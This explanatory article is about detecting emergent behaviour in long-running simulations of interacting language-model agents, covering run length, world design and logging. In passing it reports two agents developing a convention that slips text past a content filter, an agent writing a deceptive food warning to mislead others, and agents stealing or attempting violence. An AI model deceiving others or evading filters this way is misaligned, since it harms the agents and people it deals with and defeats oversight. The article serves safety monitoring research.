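# Detecting emergent behaviour in long-running simulations of interacting AI agents

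## Emergent behaviour and the proposal to catch it by simulation

Emergent behaviour in a group of AI agents is a pattern that arises from the agents' interaction and that nobody programmed into any one of them. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. In current systems, a large language model usually makes the decisions. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and tracks state.

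Much of the interest in these patterns comes from computer security. A developer can test each agent separately, find nothing wrong, and still miss failures that arise when the agents interact. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds to a catalogue of such failures kept by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers. In one of its examples, a planning agent and an agent that checks results gradually develop a shared convention for flagging their outputs, which gets text past a content filter that only looks at explicit phrasing.

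The proposal is to find such behaviour before it matters by letting several agents interact for a long time in a sandbox, a contained environment where actions are meant to have no effect outside it. Each execution of the simulation, from its starting state to its end, is called a run. A log records, in time order, everything the agents did, said, read and stored during the run. The test then measures four things: novelty (whether new kinds of activity appeared), the average length of interaction chains, the number of agents involved in a single event, and how plausible people find the behaviour.

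The proposal takes up three paragraphs at the end of the paper. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest watching a simulation for 100 steps to see "if anything odd or interesting happens", with analysts or monitors ready to capture it. They do not say whether a step is one message or a round in which every agent acts. They also give no formula for any measure, no threshold for a worrying score, and no experiment, so most of the work of developing the test remains. The part on emergence cites no sources, although their advice on testing coordination and safety relies on published benchmarks. They expect watching for emergent behaviour to matter more, and to become part of routine monitoring, as deployments become persistent, for instance in a fleet of service robots or a network of dialogue agents that converse continuously.

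### Three meanings of "emergent"

People use "emergent" to mean at least three different things. A pattern can be unprogrammed, meaning that no one wrote it into an agent. It can be group-level, meaning that a group can have it but a single agent can't, as with a division of labour. It can also be unexpected, which depends on the observer.

Behaviour can be emergent in one of these senses without being emergent in the others. A queue of agents at a shop counter is group-level and perhaps unprogrammed, but it surprises nobody. One agent that finds a bug in the simulated physics may surprise its designers without any group pattern. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt use more than one sense, since their definition concerns programming and interaction, but "odd or interesting" concerns surprise. The distinction matters because a measure built for one sense can score zero on behaviour that is emergent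 in another.

"Unprogrammed" is also a weak criterion for emergence in language-model agents. Nobody writes their behaviour line by line, so nearly everything they do meets it, including habits the model picked up from human text. For these agents, the definition has to rely mainly on interaction. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that negotiation, coordination and deception rarely come from the model alone, and arise once a developer has given it memory, planning and tools and placed it among other agents. They conclude that researchers need to observe agents in context as well as inspect the model's internals. This is a reason to simulate the agents, but not yet a reason to run the simulation for a long time.

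### Weak emergence, and why the run has to be long

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines a kind of emergence for a system S of many parts, whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule D. The system's external conditions are its starting state and whatever enters from outside later. A large-scale property P of S is weakly emergent if one can derive P from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D repeatedly and looking at the result. Bedau contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole has a power over its parts that the parts do not themselves supply. He finds that notion "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to science.

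His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours are alive. These two rules make up all of D. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, is a shape of five living cells. After 100 steps it has spread into a scatter of stable blocks, unstable clusters and one "glider", a small shape that travels across the grid. After 150 steps it is still growing, irregularly. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to let it run. At step 1,103 it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

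An observer who stopped at step 100 would have seen less than a tenth of that history and would probably have guessed wrong about the end. Even with simple rules and a complete early record, then, an observer may have no indication of when to stop. The example does not show that 100 steps are too few for a world of language-model agents, because steps in the two systems are not comparable. In general, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary starting pattern in the Game of Life will ever settle, because one can build a universal computer inside the game. The effort of deriving the system's behaviour grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to see.

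Chance also makes it necessary to run a simulation more than once. If D involves random events, Bedau counts their outcomes among the external conditions. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a single run shows only one of many possible histories. Even in the deterministic Game of Life, results vary with the starting grid. Bedau displays two random starting grids, one of which had produced a glider by step 26, while the other had produced none by step 115. To learn how often gliders appear, one has to run many grids and count.

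Some philosophers doubt that weak emergence is a feature of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's (2013) objection that "cannot be derived except by simulation" describes only what we can work out. Bedau replies, in effect, that the claim is about which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. On his view, even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to simulate, though it would do so faster than we do. He concedes that he has no proof of this for the R pentomino, only a good deal of experience. The dispute changes little for someone trying to detect emergent behaviour, since on either view no shortcut is currently known.

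Weak emergence is everywhere, and Bedau concedes that most of it is uninteresting. Running a simulation for long enough produces the patterns, but a person or a program still has to pick out the few that deserve attention.

### How people noticed it in three earlier simulations

In Tierra, software did the first part of the picking out. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer seeded with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Random errors altered the copies, and when memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed old and faulty programs. Ray used a simulated machine partly for containment, because self-copying code that evolved in a real computer's machine language might have become a virus that was hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs were only data to the computer running the simulation.

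Tierra's automated "genebank manager" watched for new genotypes (new sequences of instructions), but named them and saved them to disk only after they had reproduced twice, with at least one identical offspring. With each genotype it recorded the immediate ancestor, the time of origin, and counts of the instructions and errors in the first two reproductions. One genotype it named, 45aaa, arose from a one-bit error in an instruction of the ancestor. The error turned the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program born with that error measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring that lacked the copying routine.

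Such offspring could still reproduce, because Tierra barred programs only from overwriting one another, not from executing a neighbour's code. When 45aaa searched for a copying routine, it found and used a neighbour's. Parasites of this sort typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They were followed by hosts that resisted them, "hyper-parasites" that took over a parasite's processor to copy themselves, programs that could reproduce only in clusters, and finally 27-instruction cheaters that exploited the clusters.

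The manager could register 45aaa as new, but Ray established by experiment that it was a parasite. Parasitism is a relation between two programs, and 45aaa could reproduce alongside the ancestor but not in isolation. This division of labour seems sensible because several days of running the manager yielded more than 29,000 genotypes.

The hide-and-seek experiment depended much more on people watching. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the work, which was done mostly at the AI company OpenAI. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn reward. The one to three hiders scored a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when any of them was seen. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The arena held boxes and ramps that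 agents could move or lock in place, but touching these earned no reward.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter, which worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

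The team logged how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, across three independent training runs. Shelter building shows up clearly in those numbers, but box-riding, the more surprising development, shows up only as a slight increase in box movement. Reward was no better a guide, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had found the defence against box-riding, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues say that such statistics are ambiguous (total movement does not indicate direction) and that inventing enough of them will become difficult and laborious in larger worlds. They also expect plain observation, their other method, to become intractable.

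In both of these simulations the programs themselves changed, over as many as 2.86 billion executed instructions in Tierra and hundreds of millions of games in hide-and-seek. The agents of Smallville, a small simulated town, had a fixed language model and changed only through what they remembered. *Generative Agents* (2023) reports running 25 of them for two game days on the model then behind ChatGPT. Each agent started with a paragraph describing its occupation and some acquaintances. Everything it perceived afterwards went into its "memory stream", a list of time-stamped records in plain English. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe. By the end of the run, 12 other agents had heard about the party and five agents had turned up.

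The researchers found this by interviewing all 25 agents at the end, with questions such as "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" Whenever an agent said yes, they located the conversation in its memory stream where it had learned of the party. They used the same method to find that knowledge of another agent's candidacy for mayor had spread from one agent to eight. Checking the memory stream guards against invented answers, but it is less effective when an agent fails to recall something it has heard. In interviews for a separate study of how believable the agents were, an agent named Rajiv said he had not been following the election closely, even though he had heard about the candidate.

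Zhang and colleagues cite the party as behaviour that was not pre-programmed. The invitations, decorating and attendance were not, but the idea of a party came from the researchers running the simulation. The spread of the news was also expected. *Generative Agents* states beforehand that agents should pass on important information, and the interview questions follow from that expectation. The party is therefore a good example of an unprogrammed, group-level pattern, but not of a surprising one. Interview questions written in advance would not have caught box-riding, because nobody would have known to ask about it. Tierra's manager, which has a general trigger based on whether anything similar has reproduced before, is the closest of the three to what Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt have in mind.

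### The steps of the method

The proposal starts with defining a world, including its places, objects, rules and starting knowledge, and deciding how long to run it. The next step is the log, and Smallville shows why it should record what agents read and heard as well as what they said. An agent called Klaus said in his interview that Isabella had invited him to the party, while the researchers' account of the run says another agent, Maria, invited him the night before it. Both may have asked him, and only a record of the conversations could settle it.

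The third step is to extract countable events from the raw log, each with a time, a type and a list of participants, and to link those that occur in response to one another. For example, Isabella asks Maria to help decorate the cafe, Maria invites Klaus, and Klaus comes to the party. These linked events form an interaction chain of length three. The measures then apply to the events and links. The first two events involve two agents each and the party involves five, and a novelty score would depend on whether the run had contained anything like a party before.

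People or a language model still have to interpret numbers like these to identify the pattern and judge whether it makes sense. A high score might come from agents holding a party or from a bug.

The last step is to compare the result with a baseline, which is a run or an altered log with the interaction removed. Ray's test of 45aaa in isolation was a very clean example. Baker and colleagues trained other agents without the game, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes substantially less when the reward covered everything they could observe, which is some evidence that competition was driving the tool use. For the party, the baseline would be the number of agents who would have been at Hobbs Cafe at five o'clock anyway, since Maria, for example, was a regular customer. Running the town again without conversations would give a figure, though the researchers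 chose not to re-run it for their believability study because altered runs drift into different states and become hard to compare.

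## Designing the world and choosing how long to run it

The designer of a simulation decides in advance much of what its agents can do to one another. Agents cannot build up shared rules if nothing they write outlasts a conversation, and they have little to quarrel over if nobody can run out of food or money. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt leave these choices open. Two platforms from 2026 differ greatly in these choices, and both are described in enough detail to show some of the consequences.

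### Scarcity, death and lasting notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a 50-by-50 grid in which an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Each run starts with 20 agents in random places, all using the same open language model. Every agent begins with 50 units of energy and loses one per step whatever it does, so an agent that never obtains more is dead by step 50. Food restores energy, but every agent dies of old age after 100 steps. An agent with energy to spare can use some of it to produce a child. The child inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's personality, which is a list of eight numbers for traits such as honesty, openness and dominance.

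At each step, the program shows every agent the food, agents and artifacts within a fixed radius, along with messages that neighbours have just broadcast. The agent also sees its energy, its remaining time and a short note it wrote to itself on the previous step. It replies with one action, a new note to itself and, optionally, a message to everyone within its radius. It can move, give or take energy, reproduce, or create, change, carry off or destroy an artifact. Every artifact is a text of at most 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Once all the agents have replied, the program carries out their actions in random order.

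An agent's memory is almost entirely its note to itself, which holds at most 250 tokens. The note is lost when the agent dies, and the language model never changes, so a group can keep knowledge for longer than one lifetime only by passing it on in messages or storing it in artifacts. An artifact can last forever if its maker wishes, and any agent that later steps onto its cell reads the text. Much of what accumulates is therefore text in artifacts, which an analyst can easily find in the log.

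Messages reach only agents within the radius, so news has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. All eight versions of the world use the same radius, so they give no evidence about which communication range is best. *TerraLingua* cites an experiment by Nisioti and colleagues in which groups of language models innovated most when each model could talk to only some of the others. One plausible reason is that separated subgroups have time to develop different ideas before sharing them.

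The base version of the world, CORE, has scarce food concentrated in one or a few regions. Six of the other seven versions change one thing each, and the seventh, ABUNDANCE, changes two. The team ran every version with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws), stopping each run after 3,000 steps or when all the agents had died, whichever came first.

| Condition | Change from CORE | Average lifetime of the population, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
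|---|---|---|---|
| INERT | Agents can write artifacts but never see them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| CORE | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| NO MOTIVATION | The prompt gives only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| LONG MEMORY | Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| ABUNDANCE | Plentiful, evenly spread food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| CREATIVE | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |

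The remaining two conditions are ARTIFACT COST, where each artifact takes 10 units of energy, and NO PERSONALITY. *TerraLingua* plots the average population lifetimes for both but doesn't give the figures. A population still alive at step 3,000 counts as having lasted 3,000 steps, so any average that includes such a population understates the true lifetime.

The CREATIVE result is the easiest to explain, because its agents spent their turns writing and rewriting artifacts and neglected to eat or reproduce. The effect of memory is more surprising. Showing agents 20 steps of history instead of one cut their average lifetime by more than half. The team attributes this to "cognitive load", meaning that the agents had more to read and made less stable decisions, but it did not measure load directly. A stronger model might cope better with the longer history.

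The LONG MEMORY and ABUNDANCE conditions give agents the same history and differ only in food, so comparing them isolates the effect of food. The populations with plenty of food died out sooner. They were also more aggressive, which the team suggests is because agents who did not need one another's help turned to defending territory. I'd treat these results as tentative, since each condition had five runs and lifetimes varied widely.

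INERT populations survived longest, but their artifacts formed much shorter lines of descent than CORE's. A designer who tuned the world only for survival would have chosen the version in which agents built least on one another's work.

The prompt's wording also matters. The CORE prompt ends with three sentences of encouragement, which tell agents that they have no set goal and may "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight", and hint that artifacts have effects to discover. NO MOTIVATION omits these sentences. Its populations lasted almost as long, but each agent produced fewer than half as many artifacts, so some of the writing in CORE is probably a response to the encouragement.

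### Rules that the agents can change

TerraLingua's agents can write laws, but nothing in the software enforces them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town where a law that passes can alter the world itself. The company Emergence AI built the platform. The town has more than 40 places and follows New York's time and weather. Ten agents live there, each with a role such as risk researcher or conflict mediator.

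Agents act through more than 120 tools, which are functions they can call. About 30 are always available, and about 40 more appear when an agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to 50 others depend on circumstances. For example, an agent must be at the town hall to vote and at the library to do research. The software enforces these conditions whatever the agent believes or claims. Agents therefore have to discover what they can do by going to places, where they meet one another.

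Their memory is far richer than that of TerraLingua's agents. The platform automatically keeps a time-stamped record of what each agent saw, did and said, which the agent can search. Each agent also writes and rereads a diary, and a separate store holds its relationship with every other agent, including alliances, conflicts and level of trust. An agent in this town can therefore hold a grudge for a week without copying it into a note at every step, as a TerraLingua agent would have to.

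The scarce resource is a currency called "ComputeCredits". Each agent starts with three credits, needs them to recharge its energy, and dies if its energy reaches zero. At regular intervals, agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant of more credits. They can also give credits away or steal them. Survival therefore depends partly on the other agents' good opinion. New agents join the town only if the existing ones vote to create them.

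A proposal with 70% support can amend the constitution, redistribute credits, register a tool that an agent has written, or create or delete an agent. Akkil and colleagues define the threshold as 70% of the agents present at the town hall, but the constitution the agents read defines it as 70% of all agents. In one of their examples, a proposal passed with the support of the proposer and six others, or seven out of ten, which fits the constitution. The ambiguity matters more as agents die. Two agents alone in the hall could amend the constitution if only those present count, whereas three survivors would have to be unanimous if all living agents count, because two out of three is 67%.

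Four further language-model agents work behind the scenes. One carries out proposals that have passed, one writes a daily newspaper, and the other two review blog posts and code, rejecting posts that are too short or lack a picture. Any interpretation of the log has to account for these agents' influence on the town's public life.

The prompts also encourage drama. The conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict", and every agent's prompt lists punching among the ways to gain influence while warning that violence is criminal. Akkil and colleagues deliberately included tools for assault, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. The platform can also stage shocks such as a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage. These choices make it more likely that something will happen within two weeks, but a punch is weaker evidence of emergence when the designers supplied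 both the tool and a motive.

The last design choice is which models to mix. Akkil and colleagues ran four worlds with a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini) and a fifth in which all four models shared the ten roles. Comparing a model's agents in the mixed world with its agents in the single-model world is one way to measure how the other models influence them. But Gemini drove only three agents in the mixed world (the mediator, resource strategist and behaviour analyst) and all ten in its own. A difference between the two averages could therefore come from the roles, so it is fairer to compare agents in the same role.

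### The case for worlds that change with their agents

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that simulations should go much further in this direction. They say most current simulations give agents predefined tasks in a closed environment and score them on narrow measures, whereas in real societies people and institutions change each other. Coalitions, institutional breakdown and cultural drift either don't occur in a world with fixed rules or occur only in forms the designer allowed for.

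Chen and colleagues propose three remedies. Scenarios should keep changing in response to agents' actions and outside input, agents and their environment should reshape each other, and agents should have enough memory and capacity for reflection to take on new roles. They regard unpredictability as something to design for, and want to judge agents partly by whether they go beyond the tasks set for them. They also suggest treating failures such as hallucination or drifting memory as research opportunities, since these can reveal hidden assumptions in a system's design.

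The paper argues a position and reports no experiment comparing fixed and changing worlds, but TerraLingua includes a small one. What agents write changes what later agents encounter in CORE but not in INERT. CORE's agents produced more artifacts each and built longer lines of descent, which supports Chen and colleagues' position, but only for textual changes. Artifacts in TerraLingua cannot move food or block a path, a limit that *TerraLingua* proposes to remove. Emergence World lets agents change what is possible, but across its five worlds they added only two tools and no new members in a fortnight.

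A changing world makes emergent behaviour harder to detect. If each run drifts towards different rules, eventually no two runs share the same world, and an unfamiliar action on day 12 may only be a response to a tool that appeared on day 11. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks good ways to evaluate emergent behaviour, and they list computing costs, hallucination and biases inherited from training data among the other unsolved problems. A reasonable compromise is to let the rules change only through a mechanism that leaves a dated entry in the log, as Emergence World's votes do. An analyst can then match each new behaviour to the rules in force at the time.

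### How many agents

A population of ten or 20 agents is a very small society. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 on maps with over a million cells. They could do this because their agents use no language model. Each agent has its own neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, but no memory, goal or reward. The agent must gather water, energy and "biomass", the material for making offspring. A child receives a copy of its parent's network with a little random noise added to the weights, so behaviour changes only because some lines of descent leave more offspring than others.

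The team repeated its experiments on maps from 64 by 64 cells up to 1,024 by 1,024. Agents with a compass evolved long expeditions inland to collect resources, but less reliably on small maps. Agents that could see their surroundings evolved better foraging and attacking than agents that could not, again more reliably on large maps. Some behaviours appeared only when the world and its population were big enough. But the team scaled the starting population in proportion to the area, so comparing map sizes doesn't show whether the extra agents or the extra room mattered.

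It's unclear how far this carries over to language-model agents. Evolved agents start from random networks and have to discover even eating, while language models have already learned in training what a treaty or a threat is, so twenty of them can form an alliance in their first few steps. I would still expect some group-level patterns to require larger populations. A town of ten can split into two camps, but it is probably too small to develop the layers of organisation that *TerraLingua* suggests could emerge in larger populations.

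### Is 100 steps enough?

The 100 steps that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest happen to equal the maximum lifespan in TerraLingua. A run of that length would include some descendants of the 20 founders, since agents can reproduce almost immediately (one artifact from step 1 is a greeting from "Offspring1"). But it would end just as the last founder died, so it could not show whether anything the founders started would outlive them.

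It would also poorly predict which worlds last. At step 100, the average CREATIVE population had about eight steps left and the average CORE population more than 1,500. CREATIVE might well have looked more promising based on the number of artifacts per agent.

Much happens early. One agent had claimed an area as its own by step 4, and another had set up a "collaboration wiki" with instructions for contributors by step 30. The late examples that *TerraLingua* prints show a conflict. An artifact from step 2,603 contains an order for all agents to report to a command hub. Several declarations of independence follow over the next 104 steps, and a renewed threat against anyone who collaborates without permission appears at step 2,790. At least 26 full lifetimes had passed before this conflict began. However, the team chose these examples for illustration, and nobody has shown that such a conflict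 couldn't break out at step 50.

The number 100 has a different meaning in the other two systems. In the mixed town of Emergence World, an agent named Kade took 4,122 actions over the run, so 100 actions would cover about nine hours of the run. Bejjani and colleagues normally ran their worlds for two million steps. By step 5,000 of one example, every agent that had started on dry land was dead, and the survivors could not yet search efficiently for resources.

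A better unit of run length is whatever drives change in the simulated world. For an evolving population, that is the generation, and TerraLingua's cap of 3,000 steps allows for at least 30. For a town, it might be the election or the grant round. The two 2026 designs are long in different senses. Kade acted about 40 times as often as any TerraLingua agent could, but no second generation followed it.

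A one-week run may be enough to predict whether a population will survive and still miss a behaviour that starts late. Akkil and colleagues' five worlds had visibly diverged within the first week, and they consider the broad outcome of each essentially settled by then. But in the town where all ten agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model observer (a language model that reads the log without taking part) flagged no violence, theft, arson or deception on the first nine dates, then flagged 29 actions over the next eight. (The counts cover 17 calendar dates, although the paper gives the run as 15 days.)

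### One long run or many short ones

Every decision by a language-model agent requires a call to the model. If the population stays at 20, a full TerraLingua run needs 20 × 3,000 = 60,000 calls, while a 100-step run needs 2,000, so a team could do 30 short runs with the calls needed for one long run. All 40 of TerraLingua's runs would have needed 2.4 million calls at full length, though early extinctions would have reduced that number and births could have increased it.

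Bejjani and colleagues can simulate far more decisions. Their largest runs took about ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor. If 60,000 agents were present throughout, two million steps would involve 120 billion decisions, two million times as many as a full TerraLingua run. Language-model simulations can't come close to that, and their designers have to trade length against other things they want. Akkil and colleagues, for example, chose cheaper models over each company's best because ten agents had to run for so many days.

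Measuring a run's behaviour also takes compute. TerraLingua's model observer judges each new artifact against the full list of earlier ones and repeats the judgement five times. If artifacts appear at a steady rate, the total text it processes grows with the square of the run's length.

Whether one long run is as useful as 30 short ones depends on how the behaviour arises. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting at any step, regardless of history. The chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 steps is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, whether the steps are in one run or split into 30 runs of 100. Now suppose it has the same chance per step, but only after agents have been accumulating artifacts for 500 steps. The 30 short runs will never show it, while the long run still has a 92% chance of showing it. Separate tests of each agent are also least likely to find behaviour that depends on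 history, which I think is the best argument for long runs.

Short runs can all happen at the same time, whereas the steps of a long run have to follow one another. At ten seconds a step, 3,000 steps take more than eight hours, and a town tied to New York's clock needs 15 days for a 15-day run. Doing many short runs also shows how common a behaviour is. A behaviour that doesn't appear in five runs could still occur in as many as 45% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 runs without it, that limit falls to about 10%. TerraLingua's five seeds per condition are therefore enough to reveal large differences between conditions, but too few to show that a behaviour is rare. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their worlds several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but they report figures from only one run per world, so readers cannot see how much the figures varied between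 runs.

A sensible plan is to start with short runs to find crashes and populations that starve, then do a few runs lasting many generations, saving the complete state of the world at intervals. If a conflict broke out at step 2,600, a team could restart ten times from step 2,500 with different random draws. Ten restarts of 200 steps would take 40,000 calls, fewer than another full run, and would show whether the conflict was already likely at step 2,500 or happened by chance.

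### Closed worlds and live ones

Restarts like these work best in a closed world such as TerraLingua, where everything the agents encounter comes from the simulation. Emergence World instead gives agents real weather, news and internet access, on the grounds that deployed agents will have to respond to events their operators did not script. Real events, such as a rainstorm or a breaking news story, can reveal habits that a scripted world would never provoke.

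Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that, with live input, nobody can cleanly attribute long-run behaviour to any one feedback loop inside the simulation. If the agents started hoarding credits, for example, the cause might be their dealings with one another or an article about a bank failure. This is a serious problem for a test meant to find patterns that arise from interaction.

A team can partly control for differences in live data between runs. It can switch off the live signals, and all five worlds in the study received weather and news on identical schedules. It could also record a live feed once and replay it in every run. Web searches are harder to control because agents in different runs will ask different questions, and stored answers exist only for questions already asked.

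Even a closed world is repeatable only while its model remains available. Akkil and colleagues warn that nobody can reproduce their runs exactly once companies retire the model versions they used. TerraLingua's agents instead use a model that anyone can download and keep.

Containment is the other concern. Akkil and colleagues describe their environment as "not a sandbox" when comparing it with earlier simulations, but elsewhere they say that agents have internet access "within sandboxed limits", which they don't specify. Even reading a web page carries some risk, because every request sends some information out and the page can contain text written to manipulate the agent. For a test meant to provoke unexpected behaviour, I think a closed world with recorded news is the better default. Live access makes more sense later, to check whether a pattern found in the closed world persists when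 agents encounter real events.

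## Turning the log into events and links

The measures are computed from events and links, but a simulation produces only raw records: an agent moved one cell east, an agent broadcast 20 words, the program subtracted a unit of energy. An analyst has to turn those records into events afterwards, using only what the simulation saved. If the log of a 15-day run has a gap, the analyst can't fill it by running the simulation again, because the second run will go differently.

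### What to record

| Record | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|
| Actions and messages | What the agents did and said |
| Reads | Influence through notes, posts and other artifacts |
| Memory writes | What an agent carried forward from earlier events |
| Tool calls, with their results | What an agent learned from a search or a calculation |
| Failed attempts | Behaviour that the software prevented |
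| World state | Ordinary causes, such as hunger or a blocked path |
| Model version | Changes that come from a new model |
| Random seed and order of execution | Outcomes that depended on luck |

Reading doesn't change the world, so it is easy to omit from a log. Yet agents in these worlds exert much of their influence through text that one leaves and another finds. In *TerraLingua*, for example, an agent made path markers to find its way around the grid, and other agents later used them to navigate and gather food. If the log held only actions and messages, an analyst would see one agent writing text and others later walking to food, but not the reading that connected them.

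Even "read" needs a definition, because TerraLingua's agents can see an artifact's name without stepping onto its cell to read the text. One agent made an artifact called FoodWarning1 and wrote in it that the south was short of food. Another agent could have turned away after seeing only the name, and a log of opened texts would miss that.

The simplest complete record of what agents read is the full prompt behind each decision. As long as the model stays the same, an earlier event can affect an agent's next choice only if it has left some trace in that prompt. Prompts also take little space to store. If each prompt were 2,000 tokens long, the 60,000 decisions of a full TerraLingua run would total 120 million tokens, or roughly half a gigabyte of text.

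The log should also include any reasoning that the model writes before it acts. FoodWarning1 reads like a helpful notice, but its maker's reasoning described a plan to mislead the others and get "a clear path" to the food. Without that reasoning, an analyst might well have classified this event as cooperation. However, such reasoning is not always a faithful account of why a model acted.

The log needs to record both what an agent wrote to memory and what the program kept. When a TerraLingua agent's note to itself runs over the limit, the program keeps only the end, so a promise at the start is lost. Akkil and colleagues log every tool call in Emergence World, including those that agents use to look up old memories.

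Failed attempts matter even when they leave the world unchanged. If an Emergence World agent kept trying and failing to delete a rival, a safety team would certainly want to know. TerraLingua prevents many failures by offering an agent only the actions that are possible at that moment, so its log needs to include those options. For example, an agent can take energy only from a neighbour, so a run without theft may be one in which few agents met.

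If two TerraLingua agents choose to step onto the same food, only one can occupy the cell, so the random order in which they move can determine which one eats. Chih-Chun Chen (2013), in *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems*, warns that different orders can lead to radically different outcomes from the same starting conditions, and treats the ordering rule as an extension of the model.

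### What a tracing standard provides

Teams can start from OpenTelemetry's draft standard for AI agents instead of inventing their own log format. OpenTelemetry is a project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start and finish time, and the identifier of the "parent" span that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as the set of spans that follow from a single operation, such as someone pressing a button on a website.

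OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for what agents do, including calling a tool and retrieving stored data. It has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the type of any error and the random seed. Reusing a seed only makes the same result "more likely", so the log must also contain the model's outputs.

The format also records the model a program requested, such as "gpt-4", separately from the one that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". If a provider switched the general name to a newer model partway through a long run, every agent's behaviour might change at once, and an analyst without the version numbers could mistake the change for a new social norm.

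The standard makes recording prompts and replies optional because they may contain personal information. A default trace could show that agent B called a model at 10:04 and used 900 tokens, but not what B read or said. A closed simulation has no customers to protect, so its operators can record all prompts and replies. They will still have to add some data themselves, because the April 2026 version has no field for the state of the world and no operation for writing to memory. A memory write appears only if the agent makes it through a tool.

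The standard is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this part of its work to a separate repository in June 2026. The repository still labelled the conventions as in development and had no official release by 21 August. Anyone who adopts the conventions should note which version they used.

OpenTelemetry records causes in a way that suits simulations well. A span has at most one parent, but it can link to any number of other spans that helped cause it, including spans in other traces. When one program calls another, the call carries the identifiers needed to connect them. No call connects an agent to a note it finds a week later, so the simulator would have to store the writer's span identifier with the note and add a link whenever another agent reads it.

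### From raw lines to events

The following invented log, with five agents named A to E, is small enough to check by hand.

| Event | What happens | Agents | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | A posts a food offer | A | Post |
| e2 | B replies to A | A, B | Reply |
| e3 | A transfers food to B | A, B | Transfer |
| e4 | C posts a note | C | Post |
| e5 | B messages D about the offer | B, D | Message |
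| e6 | D requests food from A | A, D | Request |
| e7 | E replies to C | C, E | Reply |
| e8 | A, B and D make an agreement on a rota | A, B, D | Agreement |

The true causal links are e1–e2–e3–e5–e6–e8 and e4–e7. An analyst of a real run would not know these links in advance. To produce the table, they would have to split the raw log into units, give each unit a type and identify its participants. They would then have to look for the links.

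Dividing the log into events is hard because agents rarely reach an agreement in one line. The raw log behind e8 might contain a proposal from A and acceptances from B and D. An analyst could treat these lines as one event with three agents or as three events. The choice affects the length of the chain and the number of agents per event.

*TerraLingua* marks activity at three scales. Its model observer labels events that last a single step, behaviours that span several steps, and "emergent" patterns such as a specialised role. Each label comes with a description, a confidence score and references to the supporting log lines, so a person can check it. When a group's log was too long for the model to process at once, the team split it into overlapping segments and combined the results. This method could miss an exchange that spans more than one segment, and it could count an exchange inside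 an overlap twice unless the team removes duplicates.

The next step is to assign types, and a formal method for this comes from older simulations whose agents follow explicit rules. Chen, Nagl and Clack (2007), in *Specifying, detecting and analysing emergent behaviours in multi-level agent-based simulations*, proposed describing group behaviour as "complex events". In Chih-Chun Chen's later definitions, a simple event is a change of state that results from executing one rule once. A complex event is a structure of such executions and the changes they produce, and can range from one simple event to the whole simulation.

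An event type is a specification, and every event that satisfies it belongs to the type. A complex event type is defined recursively as either a simple event type or a set of complex event types and the relations between them. These relations can be composition, as when an offer, a reply and a transfer make up a trade, or set membership, as when trades and gifts both count as exchanges. An analyst can therefore define "trade" once and have a program search every run for it.

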